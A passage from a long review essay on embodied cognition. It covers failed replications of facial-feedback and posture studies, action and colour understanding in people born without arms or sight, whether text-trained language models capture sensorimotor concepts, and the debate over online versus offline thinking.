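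Seventeen laboratories tested more than 1,800 people and did not find the effect. Noah and colleagues suggested that this was because the new studies had used a video camera and the original had not. They found the effect without a camera but not with one, though the difference between the two conditions was only marginally significant. Coles and colleagues then ran another study across many laboratories, without a camera, and the pen again did not produce the effect.

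The same study by Coles and colleagues, with 3,878 people in 19 countries, did find that deliberate smiles raise reported happiness. This is the most secure result in the area, but it does not show how smiling has this effect. People who smile on request know they are smiling, and may think of happy occasions or infer a good mood from the smile, whereas people holding a pen between their teeth may not notice that they are smiling.

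Azaad examined claims about motivation, such as that leaning forward makes people keener to approach things and reclining makes them less keen. He analysed 51 significant results from 18 publications using z-curve, a method that looks at how far significant results clear the usual threshold. When studies have enough participants to detect a real effect, most of their significant results clear it easily. If many only just clear it, the studies were probably too small, or chance and selective analysis played a large part. Azaad estimated that only 21% of the results (uncertainty interval 13% to 25%) would be significant again if someone repeated the studies exactly, with the same number of people. When he replaced half the results with simulated ones from well-powered studies, the estimate was still only around 50%.

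His reading of individual papers suggests how this came about. Many of the studies measured motivation by the difference in electrical activity between the left and right front of the brain. Researchers could record this difference at three pairs of electrodes, and some tested each pair separately and counted success at any one as support. In one study, people looked at erotic and neutral pictures while leaning forward or reclining. The researchers claimed support for their theory because posture mattered for the erotic pictures but not for the neutral ones, although the difference between those two effects was not significant.

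An expected replication rate of 0.21 means that about 21 per cent of the significant results would be expected to replicate, not that posture has a 21 per cent chance of affecting motivation. Azaad notes that small studies of a real but weak effect would also replicate badly, and that a few sound findings may be mixed in with many unsound ones. Some researchers reply that replications fail because they miss details of the original setting. Their published guidelines ask replicators to consider even the surroundings on the way to the laboratory. Azaad answers that nobody could meet that standard, because the original papers did not report such details.

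### What the failures refute

Theories of simulation and theories of bodily feedback make different claims, although writers often cite the evidence for both together. Barsalou's simulations take place in the brain, and in Grush's account of imagination the muscles do nothing. Either theory could be true even if holding a pen between the teeth had no effect on mood. The pen and posture results mainly weaken the idea that the current state of the face or trunk continually influences thought and feeling. The failure to replicate the action-sentence effect bears more directly on simulation theories, because the effect was supposed to show that understanding involves simulation. Even so, it removes one piece of evidence and does not affect the imaging and stimulation studies.

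If supporters use this defence to blame every failure on the particular task, while counting every success as evidence for simulation, no result could count against the theory. Barsalou made the same complaint about amodal theories. A fair test has to include results that simulation theorists predicted but did not find, and language research has produced several.

In a common task, people read a sentence such as "The ranger saw the eagle in the sky" and then say whether a pictured object appeared in it. They answer faster if the picture shows the eagle with its wings spread. If the sentence put the eagle in its nest, they answer faster when the wings are folded. Zwaan and Pecher repeated experiments like this online in 2012 and again found an advantage for matching shape, along with a weaker one for matching orientation, such as showing a nail upright when the sentence implied that it was.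 A later study of nearly 4,000 people in 18 languages found no compelling evidence of an orientation advantage. The shape effect is therefore one of the better-replicated findings, while a closely related prediction has failed. But the shape effect fits both readings, since someone might first understand that the eagle is flying and then call up what a flying eagle looks like.

Memory for words provides stronger evidence that interfering with movement interferes with thought. People remember a short list of words less well if they have to keep repeating an irrelevant sound, which occupies the speech system, or if the words sound alike. Margaret Wilson and Karen Emmorey found similar effects in deaf people remembering signs. Signs with similar hand shapes are harder to remember, and repetitive hand movements disrupt memory for signs. The task is offline once the list is gone, and people do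 worse when they cannot use the movement system they would normally speak or sign with. However, holding words in mind is only part of thinking, and these effects do not show that people also use the movement system to understand the words.

Azaad identifies two further findings that look better supported than the rest. The first is that people tend to associate the side of their dominant hand with good things, for which another z-curve analysis found more robust evidence. The second is that feelings prompt actions. In a virtual-reality experiment by Eder and colleagues, a spider prompted people to move away and a flower prompted them to move closer, even when the experimenters reversed the usual consequences so that moving away brought the spider nearer. Azaad suggests that such responses may depend on overlap between the meanings of the stimulus and the movement, in which case emotion need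 not consist of movement.

Friedrich and colleagues report that the most widely accepted view is now a hybrid one, in which people use sensory or amodal formats depending on the task. They think Barsalou's and Lakoff's theories became too detailed too early, so researchers tested them unsystematically and could hardly falsify their central claims. They propose keeping only two mechanisms, simulation and the use of concrete concepts to represent abstract ones (metaphoric mapping).

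Their streamlined theory would be easier to test, but some of the evidence researchers use to support it has the same weaknesses as earlier evidence. *Grounded cognition and the representation of momentum*, for example, cites a finding that people led to think about old age took longer to decide whether strings of letters were words. But someone who understood "old" through an amodal concept might also slow down, because the concept brings slowness to mind.

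The hybrid view fits the present evidence better than either pure position, partly because it rules out so little. To make it testable, its supporters would have to say in advance which tasks depend on which format. They might predict that disrupting the hand area of the brain will make people worse at judging how to grip a frying pan but not at judging whether one belongs in a kitchen. If the disruption impaired both judgements equally, or neither, that version would be wrong.

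## What happens to thinking when a sense, movement or the whole body is missing?

People born without arms or sight have always lacked something that, according to embodied theories, is important to thought. If they understand throwing or colour as well as everyone else does, arms and sight cannot be essential to that understanding.

### What a loss should change

A thinker might need a body only while growing up, to acquire concepts (developmental dependence), or whenever they think (momentary dependence). For example, most people learn the alphabet by looking at letters, but someone who goes blind at forty can still spell. Their spelling depended on sight developmentally but no longer does.

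People who lose a limb or a sense as adults had it while they were learning, unlike people born without it. Different theories therefore make different predictions about the two groups.

| Claim | Someone who never had the limb or sense | Someone who had it and lost it |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding an action requires re-running it in one's own movement system. | Cannot properly understand what other people do with that limb. | Understands while the relevant brain areas survive, and fails if disease destroys them. |
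| Re-running an action helps, but other resources can do the job. | Has small difficulties, mostly on hard tasks. | Has small difficulties if the brain areas are damaged. |
| The body people grow up with limits the concepts they can acquire. | Lacks some concepts, or has unusual ones. | Keeps the concepts. |
| Present bodily activity is part of thinking. | Thinks differently. | Thinks differently from the day of the loss. |
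| Concepts are amodal and merely connect to the senses and movement. | Understands normally, but lacks facts that people usually pick up through that sense. | Understands normally. |

Ostarek and Bottini (2021), in *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, warn that normal performance by people who lack a sense or a movement proves less than it seems to, because most concepts draw on several senses. For example, people born without arms have watched others throw. If they understand throwing, re-running an arm movement is not strictly necessary for understanding it, but they might still be re-running what they have seen.

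Friedrich and colleagues similarly note that grounded theories never required all concepts to come from the body. Regularities in the surroundings, such as the downward pull of gravity, also shape concepts, and gravity acts on everyone. The theories can therefore accommodate much of the evidence that seems to contradict them, unless their defenders say in advance which losses should affect thinking.

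### People born without arms

When people watch someone else act, their own movement system becomes active, as if they were silently copying. Some theorists have argued that this copying is how people recognise actions quickly and predict what will happen next. Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016), in *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation*, tested this in eight experiments with people born with missing or severely shortened arms. Despite some variation among them, these people perceived, predicted, understood and remembered arm actions as efficiently as people with typical arms.

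People tend to see a moving arm slightly ahead of where it really is, unless the position ahead would be awkward for a real arm. Researchers had treated this bias as a sign that viewers silently copy the movement, but people without arms showed it too.

*Effect of biomechanical constraints in the hand laterality judgment task* describes a similar result. People take longer to judge whether a drawing shows a left or a right hand if the hand is in a position that would be uncomfortable to adopt. A man born without upper limbs was as fast and accurate as the comparison group, and awkward positions slowed him too, although he had never moved a hand or felt a phantom one. Other studies have found differences, and Ostarek and Bottini report that people born without one or both hands often take about a second longer on this task.

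The same laboratory later corrected its 2016 findings. In *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2023) added three people to the five they had previously tested on recognising actions, and compared all eight with 27 people with typical limbs.

In one experiment, an actress mimed 20 actions, such as playing the guitar. Participants saw the first third of a second of each mime, then slightly more at each step, for up to 14 steps, until they recognised it. Participants born without typical arms needed a median of 4.3 steps and the others 4.7, so the first group did not need to see more of each mime.

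In another experiment, the actor appeared only as 12 moving dots of light at the main joints. Participants watched 20 arm actions, such as fishing, and 20 other actions, such as walking backwards. The median scores out of 20 were as follows.

| | Arm actions | Other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Seven people born without typical arms | 10 | 18 |
| Comparison group | 14 | 17 |

The eighth person, who had no arms or legs, did worse than the comparison group on both kinds of action. Both groups recognised nearly all of the same arm actions when an actor mimed them in ordinary video, so the difficulty came from the dots.

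Vannuscorps and Caramazza conclude that people normally recognise an action by sight, by matching it with a stored description. When the match fails, silently copying the movement keeps it in mind for longer and gives them another chance to identify it. The two researchers compare this to patients who can no longer recognise letters by sight but can identify them by tracing their shapes. The idea fits an earlier finding that people born without arms are worse at remembering hand postures, even for a few seconds.

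This is good evidence for the middle position, that re-running an action helps but isn't necessary, though eight people is a small group. Some of them also have experience of using a hand, since four have some fingers and one has working hands attached just below the shoulders.

A defender of the stronger view could reply that these people compensated by developing unusually good vision, while everyone else relies on copying. Vannuscorps and Caramazza accept that this is possible, but answer that people born without arms use much the same brain network as others when watching actions and perform the tasks in much the same way. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* reports that some people born with facial paralysis recognise expressions efficiently, and likewise accepts that they may be compensating.

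### Losing movement later

People who lose movement as adults are less likely to have developed a different way of seeing from infancy. Many patients with apraxia, who have trouble performing familiar actions although their basic movement and sensation are intact, also have trouble recognising actions in pictures and mimes. So do many people with motor neuron disease or Parkinson's disease. Supporters of silent copying found some of these cases a compelling argument for their view.

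Vannuscorps and Caramazza raise two objections in their 2023 review of the evidence. First, these diseases usually damage more than the movement system, and many of the patients also have problems with attention or spatial judgement. Second, other patients perform actions badly but recognise them normally. One of them, J.R., had a disease that gradually destroyed tissue in the areas on both sides of the brain that plan and control movement. Over three years he got worse at performing actions, but he still recognised other people's actions as quickly and accurately as healthy people did.

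A single clear case like J.R. is enough to refute the claim that recognising actions always requires an intact movement system, but not to show that the system contributes nothing. Negri, Castiglioni and colleagues (2022), in *Language and Intelligence*, cite a review which found that damage to the motor cortex and the basal ganglia, deep brain structures that help control movement, can impair the related parts of language. *Reflections on Gregory Hickok's The myth of mirror neurons* accepts that silent copying is not the basis of understanding actions, but argues that Hickok, a leading critic, went too far in denying the motor system any significant role.

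Spinal injuries separate the brain from the limbs without damaging the brain areas that control them. According to *Embodying functionally relevant action sounds in patients with spinal cord injury*, earlier studies found that people with such injuries were less sensitive to human movement shown as dots of light. These people had grown up using their legs, so recognising movement from such a sparse display seems to depend on current signals between brain and body. But the paper's own study found that paraplegic patients recognised the sounds of leg actions as well as able-bodied people did, and as well as they recognised the sounds of arm actions, so any such dependence is limited.

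All of this evidence concerns recognising actions. Evidence about reasoning under severe paralysis comes mainly from individual cases. Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist John B. Watson proposed that thinking consists largely of tiny movements of the speech muscles. In an experiment published in 1947, the anaesthetist Scott Smith had colleagues paralyse him completely with a curare drug and keep him breathing artificially. He stayed conscious throughout and could later report what had happened around him. Jean-Dominique Bauby, a French journalist who could move little more than his left eyelid after a stroke, composed a memoir by blinking to choose letters. Stephen Hawking kept doing theoretical physics for decades after motor neuron disease left him unable to write out an equation.

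These cases refute Watson's theory and any other theory on which people must move their muscles to think. They don't count against simulation theories, which require only the brain. Bauby and Hawking also had ordinary bodies when they learned to talk and reason. None of the three men lacked a body completely, since they were alive and could still see or hear.

### Colour without sight

Colour is a cleaner test than throwing because people can perceive it only by sight. Ostarek and Bottini explain that other visual words are less useful because people born blind could connect them with experiences they have had. Blind people judge the meanings of verbs such as "glimmer" and "stare" much as sighted people do, but staring takes effort and attention, and glimmering things are often smooth. Pink has no sound or texture that would help in the same way.

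In the seventeenth century, John Locke thought that a blind person could learn to say that marigolds are yellow and still suppose that "yellow" meant their texture. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) examined what blind people know about how animals look. Twenty people born blind and 20 sighted people sorted cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or print, by shape, skin texture and colour.

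The researchers correlated the two groups' sortings, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning none. They also scored how easily sighted people could put each feature into words, with higher scores when people used the same few words.

| Feature | Agreement between blind and sighted groups | How easily sighted people describe it |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
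| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind people knew less about animals' colour than about other features of their appearance, even though colour is the easiest to describe. This suggests that they don't learn about appearance mainly by remembering what sighted people tell them. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer how an animal looks from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a crow is a bird can work out that it has wings and feathers, but can't work out in the same way that a polar bear, a sheep or a swan is white. When sorting animals by colour, sighted people put these three in one pile, while blind participants had no such group and tended to put related animals together.

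Blind people understand a lot about how colour works, even when they don't know what colour a particular thing is. The National Eye Institute's *Johns Hopkins upends adage that blind people lack deep knowledge* (2021) reports that people born blind know that two bananas are probably the same colour, and why.

In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people born blind and 59 sighted people how many colours various manufactured objects were likely to have. Both groups expected a fairy tale book to have more colours than an instruction manual, and their answers closely followed other people's ratings of how useful many colours would be for each object. Sighted people often explained their answers by describing a book they owned. Blind people tended to reason from the maker's purpose, saying for example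 that bright colours attract children.

Blind people also have some associations that seem purely sensory, though in a weaker form. In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found that people blind from early life agree that red is heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people do.

Every theory predicts that blind people will have weak knowledge of animal colours, so this finding does not favour embodied theories. On the computer model, someone without sight receives less information about colour. The strong performance on bananas and books is more informative, because it shows that people can acquire a usable concept of colour, and reason with it, without having had the experience that a simulation of colour would re-run.

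### Concepts without any senses

Large language models are programs that learn from vast amounts of text, mostly by predicting the next word. Both sides in the debate over embodiment use them as an extreme case, because a model trained only on text has never seen, touched or moved anything.

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared four language models' ratings of about 4,400 English words with people's ratings. The ratings covered features such as how pleasant a word is and how much people experience the thing it names by smell or by moving their legs. The models at first produced responses saying that they had no bodies, so the researchers asked them how much human beings experience each thing.

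Xu and colleagues then checked whether each model agreed with individual people as well as people agreed with each other. The models passed this test in 16 of 28 comparisons on features that do not mention a particular sense or movement, such as pleasantness. They passed in only 4 of 24 comparisons on the senses and 2 of 20 on movement, and all six of those passes were by GPT-4.

GPT-4, trained on images as well as text, improved on the text-only GPT-3.5 most for features that people associate with sight. Google's image-trained model showed the same pattern more weakly. This suggests that training on images helps, but the newer models differed from the older ones in other ways, and the researchers had little information about how the companies had trained any of them.

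The ratings also measure something narrower than understanding, such as how far people experience a thing with their legs. A model that predicts these ratings badly may still have learned what "kick" means. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, and follow-up studies in 2026 complicate the result in two ways.

Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, gave a small model extra training on people's ratings of about 2,400 English words. They then tested how closely its judgments of which words are alike matched people's. Agreement on 1,572 test words rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised agreement on English words to 0.58. A couple of thousand ratings cannot teach a model what the things named by all other words feel like, so some of the information was probably already in the model in a form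 it did not use. But a version trained with questions and answers improved much less, so the models partly learned how to do this particular task.

Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested 21 models on abstract words such as "justice". They asked each model to list the properties or situations that came to mind, as psychologists had asked people to do, then sorted the answers into types and compared the mix for each word with people's. Agreement between two groups of people would be about 0.97, but no model's agreement with people was above 0.38. The models gave more word associations than people did and fewer emotions and inner states, and larger models did no better. When the researchers asked for ratings on named features, the models' answers were much closer to people's, and those of larger models were closer still. The models therefore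 have much of the information about how people experience abstract things, but do not use it as people do when answering freely.

### Proofs without a living body

By late 2026, language models had proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released their models' proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem related to P versus NP that had been open since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described on his blog. Both companies supplied versions that a computer can check step by step.

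These proofs show that a system that has never had a living body can reason mathematically. Any theory on which all reasoning needs a living body, either to develop or while it is happening, is therefore false. Brooks's robots, by contrast, had bodies and got around without this kind of reasoning.

This does not mean that people reason as the models do. Two systems can reach the same answer by different steps, as a calculator and a shopkeeper do when they multiply. Where researchers have compared the steps that people and models take, they have found differences. Hauptman and colleagues gave a text-only version of GPT-4 their question about colours. Its answers resembled people's, but blind and sighted people's answers were more like each other's than like the model's.

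Current models have also learned from more than text. Developers train them on images and with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This gives the model a kind of practice with consequences, although a mistake leads to a failed check rather than physical harm. The success of late-2026 models therefore cannot show what language alone can teach.

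### How embodied theorists can reply

One reply is that language models do not think. *Computational Thought Experiments for a More Rigorous Philosophy and Science* (Oved, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2024) argues that a thinker must treat its sensations as coming from an outside world and try to explain them with a model of that world. A brain kept alive in a vat could do this, even if its sensations were false. The paper argues that language models could not, because nothing in them treats a string of text as something a speaker meant, or an image as something the world caused.

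This may be a good account of what it takes to have thoughts about coyotes. It is less clear why a proof about numbers should need it, because numbers cause no sensations. Oved and colleagues support their view with a 2024 finding that AI models could describe a ball but could not work out how a round object would affect a structure's stability. This is weak evidence about models two years later. Their requirement is also an odd way to defend the body's role in thinking, because a brain in a vat can meet it, and perhaps a program in a simulated world could too. It requires an inner model of the world, which the computer model of thinking has always included.

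A stronger reply is that people with bodies wrote the text, so a language model can pick up effects of their bodily experience without having a body. *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (2026) reasons that if bodily experience affects how people use words, patterns of word use should carry traces of it, which a program could recover. *Language writ large* similarly suggests that some of the models' apparent understanding comes from constraints built into human language, which show up when there is enough text.

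The reply is probably right about where the models' knowledge comes from, and the results of extra training on ratings fit it. So a language model is not a clean test of thinking without bodies, because people with bodies wrote the text it learned from. But accepting the reply weakens embodied theories in another way. If a thinker can get what it needs from words, the bodily experience behind a concept can be someone else's, and can have ended long before the thinking starts. People born blind learn about colour this way. This is a form of developmental dependence, and a defender of the computer model can accept it, since the need for knowledge to come in through somebody's senses is compatible with the model.

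Embodied theorists can also point to how much text language models need. Xu and colleagues note that GPT-3 learned from as much text as a person could read in 20,000 years, whereas children learn to talk and reason in a few years, while handling things and moving about. They take this as a sign that learning from language alone is possible but inefficient. The comparison suggests that people learn differently, but it cannot show how much of the difference is due to the body, because children also have brains shaped by evolution and adults who talk to them about what they are looking at. To separate these influences, researchers would have to compare learners that differ only in whether they can act on their surroundings, and it is easier to build such learners artificially than to find them.

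## Is there a real line between online and offline thinking?

The paralysed journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby composed the sentences of his memoir in his head and memorised them before his assistant arrived to take them down. Composing the passages about his earlier life was offline thinking by Margaret Wilson's definition, because nothing in his hospital room was relevant to them. Some radical theorists agree that people do this but deny that it involves a separate kind of thinking.

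### Wilson's defence of offline thought

By Wilson's definition, thinking about something distant or past cannot be situated. She was replying to writers who disliked the phrase "situated cognition" because it implies that some thinking is not situated. People can work out what would have happened in other circumstances and picture places they know only from description. Wilson thought these abilities were arguably what makes thought human.

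Wilson's opponents could accept all this and still argue that situated thinking is the foundation of human cognition, because early humans lived by hunting and escaping predators. Wilson thought this picture of early humans was wrong. Meat came late to the human diet, and even after hunting began, most calories probably came from gathering. Gatherers benefit from remembering the terrain, coordinating with companions and considering the effects of last week's rain. Picking food takes no obvious skill that other foraging animals lack. Fleeing predators is an ancient ability that humans share with many species, while the specifically human ways of avoiding them probably relied on prevention and warning.

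Wilson also pointed to abilities that set humans apart from earlier species, such as shaping tools to a mental template, talking about absent things and making pictures. Barsalou had suggested that early people used language mainly to influence what others were doing at that moment, such as during a hunt. Wilson replied that some of his own examples, such as describing distant terrain to people who had never seen it, involve absent things. Rodney Brooks had argued that such abilities must have been easy for evolution because they appeared so late. Wilson concluded that they were hard, because easy solutions tend to evolve repeatedly, as eyes have, but only one living species makes tools to a template, talks and draws.

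This is a good case that offline thinking is old and important, but it does not show where online thinking ends and offline thinking begins, because several of her examples involve both. A toolmaker holds the stone and adjusts each blow to the result of the last, but the finished tool does not exist yet. It is also uncertain how much an image of the finished tool guides the work. In 1987 the archaeologist Harold Dibble argued that some stone scrapers others had classified as separate designs were the same tool at different stages of resharpening.

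Wilson also held that offline thinking reuses systems that evolved for perceiving and moving. Her distinction is therefore between the circumstances in which people think, and the same systems could be at work in both. Her critics mostly attack the stronger claim that offline thinking is a different type of process, which works on stored inner content.

### Does a thinker need to carry the past around?

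Two researchers then at Groningen, van Dijk and Withagen, in *Moving beyond on- and offline cognition*, trace the stronger claim to an assumption about time. They develop the idea in an article, *Temporalizing agency* (2015). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Psychologists usually assume that only the present moment is real.
2. If so, a past event or a future goal cannot itself affect what someone does now.
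3. People plainly do act in the light of the past and the future.
4. Something that exists now must therefore stand in for the past event or future goal, and it must persist from one moment to the next.
5. Thinking that works on these stored stand-ins, with no help from the surroundings, then looks like a separate type of thinking.
6. But the assumption about time is wrong. Following Gibson and the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, van Dijk and Withagen hold that coordinated movement makes agents and their world what they are, and movement takes time by its nature.
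7. An agent who is already spread out in time has no gap to bridge. The stand-ins are unnecessary, and offline thinking is the same coordination in a different mode.

They describe offline thinking as unstable and without content. In their view, a person is an agent only in relation to the world, and that relation falters in offline thinking.

A defender of stored stand-ins can drop the first step and keep the fourth. Even if the past is as real as the present, Tuesday's conversation can change what a person does on Friday only if something has lasted in between, as with the macaques that had seen the grooming. If the person has since flown to another country without notes, what lasted must be in the person. Van Dijk and Withagen could answer that what lasted is a changed readiness to act, not a stand-in. The dispute is then about whether that readiness counts as a representation, and a theory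 of time does not settle it.

It is also unclear what would count as "unstable". In dynamical systems theory, a state is unstable if a small disturbance pushes the system out of it. Daydreams may be unstable in this sense, but some thinking about absent things is very steady. In 2016 the chess grandmaster Timur Gareyev played 48 games at once over about 19 hours without seeing any of the boards, and won 35. He had some relevant input because he heard his opponents' moves, but an announced move does not show where the other pieces are.

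### Planning as one long activity

Kiverstein and Rietveld (2018) give a more detailed account of this kind in *Reconceiving representation-hungry cognition*, which takes up Clark and Toribio's challenge about absent things. They defend strict continuity, the thesis that higher forms of thinking grow out of lower ones that involve no representations. They accept that this commits them to the controversial hypothesis that our ancestors never needed to build and store inner representations.

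On their account, higher thinking differs from lower thinking in how far it reaches through space and time. A bacterium that swims towards a richer source of sugar is already dealing with something it has not reached. An expert ice climber prepares for the whole route as well as the next move, and someone entering a library silences their phone before reaching the reading room. In each case, small activities nest inside longer ones that constrain them. Bruineberg, Chemero and Rietveld (2018), in *General ecological information supports engagement with affordances for 'higher' cognition*, remark that "there is no light bouncing off the future", and add that even the simplest affordance involves something absent, because it is a possibility for an action that has yet to happen.

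Kiverstein and Rietveld's main example of planning is an office worker who has to catch the 17.30 train to be home for dinner. Watches, timetables and the family's dinner hour exist because many people keep to routines, and the worker has learned to follow them. Each step of the plan, from looking at the watch to locking the door, is a response to something in the surroundings.

Memory is a harder case. Shapiro described imagining his childhood home, with a Jimi Hendrix poster on his bedroom wall. According to Kiverstein and Rietveld, Shapiro is pretending to do what he did when he saw the room. He takes up the same states of readiness for action without making the movements. Like Degenaar and Myin, they argue that if seeing has no representational content, re-enacting it has none either.

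Kiverstein and Rietveld also discuss an objection to this. Someone who turns a real block of wood to see whether it matches another can rely on the wood to determine which side comes into view, but someone who only pretends to turn it seems to need an inner model for that. They reply that no model is necessary, because the person's patterns of readiness already vary systematically with the affordances in the surroundings.

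This reply concedes a lot. They define a representation in the usual way, as a stand-in that can be wrong, and give the example of misremembering the colour of a childhood home's walls. Shapiro's readiness could also be wrong, if he imagined reaching for the light switch on the wrong side of the door. It also varies with the layout of an absent room and guides what he imagines next, so it seems to fit their definition. They offer only brief suggestions about abstract thought and creative imagination, and leave the details to later work.

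Van Dijk and Rietveld (2020), in *Situated imagination*, looked for continuity between online and offline thinking in people at work. For more than a year, van Dijk observed an architecture studio that Rietveld had co-founded. The architects spent nine months of that time making an installation of suspended carpets for the headquarters of a Dutch arts fund. The carpets would support people while they stood, so that they could do without chairs. During one half-hour test in a warehouse, an architect stepped back from a carpet hanging in a metal frame and imagined a cable running through the room at the fund. In van Dijk and Rietveld's view, he was opening himself up to the larger activity of making the installation, which included the test, rather than detaching himself from the situation. They suggest that people experience such moments as imaginative when the larger activity is still undecided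 and the smaller ones pull in different directions.

The fieldwork does show how much imagining can depend on a person's surroundings. Later in the test, the same architect compared the carpet he was standing in with a photograph on his phone of a cardboard model, which helped the team solve the cable problem. But the room at the fund was still somewhere else, and he could know about it only from the photograph, his colleagues or his own memory.

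### Catching the 17.30

The two vocabularies can describe the same afternoon.

| What happens | Described as offline thinking plus action | Described as one continuous activity |
|---|---|---|
| At lunch, the worker decides to take the 17.30. | She forms a plan and stores it. | She begins a long activity that will constrain shorter ones. |
| At 16.55, a colleague suggests coffee and she declines. | She compares the time coffee would take with the departure time she remembers. | Having coffee does not attract her, because she is already getting ready to leave. |
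| At 17.05, she looks at her watch and goes. | She checks the time against her estimate of the journey. | The watch invites her to leave, as it does every day. |
| A street is closed, so she takes another. | She consults an inner map. | She knows the area, and the other street offers a way through. |

For a familiar commute, the two descriptions predict the same behaviour, but they might differ for a journey that is new to the commuter. Suppose she is in a strange city and is told that buying a ticket takes 4 minutes, the tram takes 12 and the walk takes 8. With her eyes closed, she can work out that she must leave by 17.06 to arrive by 17.30. A theorist who believes in stored content can explain this by saying that the commuter holds the three numbers in mind and adds them up. Kiverstein and Rietveld would point to her years of training in arithmetic and language, but they have not explained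 how that training yields this answer without her holding the numbers in some form.

The descriptions could also make different predictions about changes to the planner's surroundings. If planning is a kind of coordination with the surroundings, a change might disrupt it even when she still has all the information she needs. If she is consulting a stored plan, the change should matter only by distracting her. Kiverstein and Rietveld do not commit themselves to the first prediction, and their account of re-enactment lets people use their skills when the relevant things are absent. Without some such commitment, no experiment could count against strict continuity as a description of planning.

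### Looking at empty places

Some research comes close to this test. When people remember something they saw on a screen, they often look at where it was, even though the spot is now empty. *Eye Movements Actively Reinstate Spatiotemporal Mnemonic Content* describes a 2000 study in which Ryan and colleagues removed an object from a scene that people had already studied. People then looked more at the empty spot.

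Johansson, Nyström and colleagues (2022), in *Eye-movement replay supports episodic remembering*, tested whether these eye movements are associated with better memory. Sixty people saw 36 pictures for five seconds each. Half were scenes, such as a city street, and half were arbitrary arrangements of four objects. After counting backwards for 12 seconds, people recalled each picture for seven seconds in front of a blank screen and rated how well they remembered it. They believed the study was about pupil size. The more closely the sequence of eye movements during recall repeated the original sequence, the better the memory. The ratings predicted performance on a surprise test in which people picked the right picture out of four. People chose correctly for 95 per cent of the scenes and 75 per cent of the arrangements.

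This is a correlation, and a clear memory of a picture might guide the eyes without being helped by them. To find out whether looking helps, experimenters have to control where people look. Several studies that did so found a benefit, and *The function of "looking-at-nothing" for sequential sensorimotor tasks* cites evidence that recall is worse when people have to look elsewhere. However, *Less imageable words lead to more looks to blank locations* found no benefit to memory when people could look where they liked.

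A recent experiment with controlled gaze also found no clear benefit. In *The role of eye movements and covert shifts of attention*, Bhanap, Oberauer and Rosner (2026) had 28 people memorise three pairs of words, each in its own rectangle. They then heard two words and judged whether the words came from the same pair. While listening, they followed a stream of digits that appeared in the rectangle where the first word had been, in another rectangle or in the centre of the screen. They moved their eyes to the digits in one half of the experiment, and in the other half they kept looking at the centre and moved only their attention.

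Bhanap and colleagues expressed their results as Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The accuracy data were only 1.4 times as likely if the location mattered as if it did not, which is too weak to favor either hypothesis. The speed data were about 50 times as likely if the location did not matter. The researchers suspected that people had remembered the words too quickly for the location to help, so they ran a second experiment in which they tested some pairs after a delay. Looking at the right place did not improve memory in that experiment either.

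The eye movements may also depend partly on what is still on the screen. In one experiment in *The eyes don't have it*, the items to remember appeared in only half of the screen. People looked more at the places where the items had been than at other places, but only if markers for those places stayed visible. The number of looks was also unrelated to how precisely people recalled the items.

A theorist of affordances could welcome the result about markers, because it suggests that something in the present surroundings prompts people to look. But if remembering consisted in coordinating with the places people look at, looking at them should reliably help, and the evidence for that is mixed. People move their eyes while recalling a picture, but the empty places they look at contain no information about it, and they can often remember just as well without looking there.

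### Turning objects in the mind

Hand movements have a clearer effect on thought. In 1998 Mark Wexler, Stephen Kosslyn and Alain Berthoz had people do a mental rotation task while turning a joystick they could not see. People answered faster and made fewer mistakes when they turned the joystick in the same direction as the imagined figure than when they turned it in the opposite direction. Turning the joystick faster or more slowly could also speed up or slow down the mental rotation.

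The joystick had nothing to do with the figures, so by Wilson's definition the movement was not relevant to the task. The best explanation for its influence is that moving the joystick and mentally rotating the figures share some of the same mechanisms. Andreas Wohlschläger found in 2001 that even planning a movement could interfere. Mental rotation was slower when people planned to turn a hand in the opposite direction after answering, provided that the hand and the imagined object would turn about parallel axes.

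This supports Wilson's claim that offline thinking uses systems for movement. It gives less support to the idea that the thinker is coordinating with the surroundings, because planning a movement was enough to produce the effect. It also does not show that this kind of thinking requires movement, since a man born without arms could judge drawings of hands as well as anyone else.

### When the mind wanders

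Studies of mind-wandering test more directly how far people lose touch with their surroundings. In 2010 Matthew Killingsworth and Daniel Gilbert reported a study that used phones to ask 2,250 adults at random moments whether they were thinking about something other than what they were doing. The answer was yes in 46.9 per cent of replies. But in 2018 Paul Seli and colleagues found that the reported rate changed with the number of answers people could choose from, as one would expect if people can be partly on task.

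In 2008 Jonathan Smallwood and colleagues measured brain activity during mind-wandering. People pressed a key for each digit that appeared and tried not to press it for an occasional letter X. From time to time the researchers asked them whether their minds had been on the task. An electrical response to the digits, which reflects how thoroughly the brain processes them, was smaller just before people reported that their minds had wandered and just before they pressed the key for an X by mistake.

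This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a person whose mind wanders is simply taking part in a larger activity. The architect who stepped back was still working on the installation, but someone who thinks about a holiday while pressing keys is processing the screen less than before. Even if the holiday belongs to a long activity of its own, as a theorist could argue, the person is still taking in less. Van Dijk and Withagen's description of a faltering relation would lead one to expect this difference, so it fits mind-wandering better than blindfold chess.

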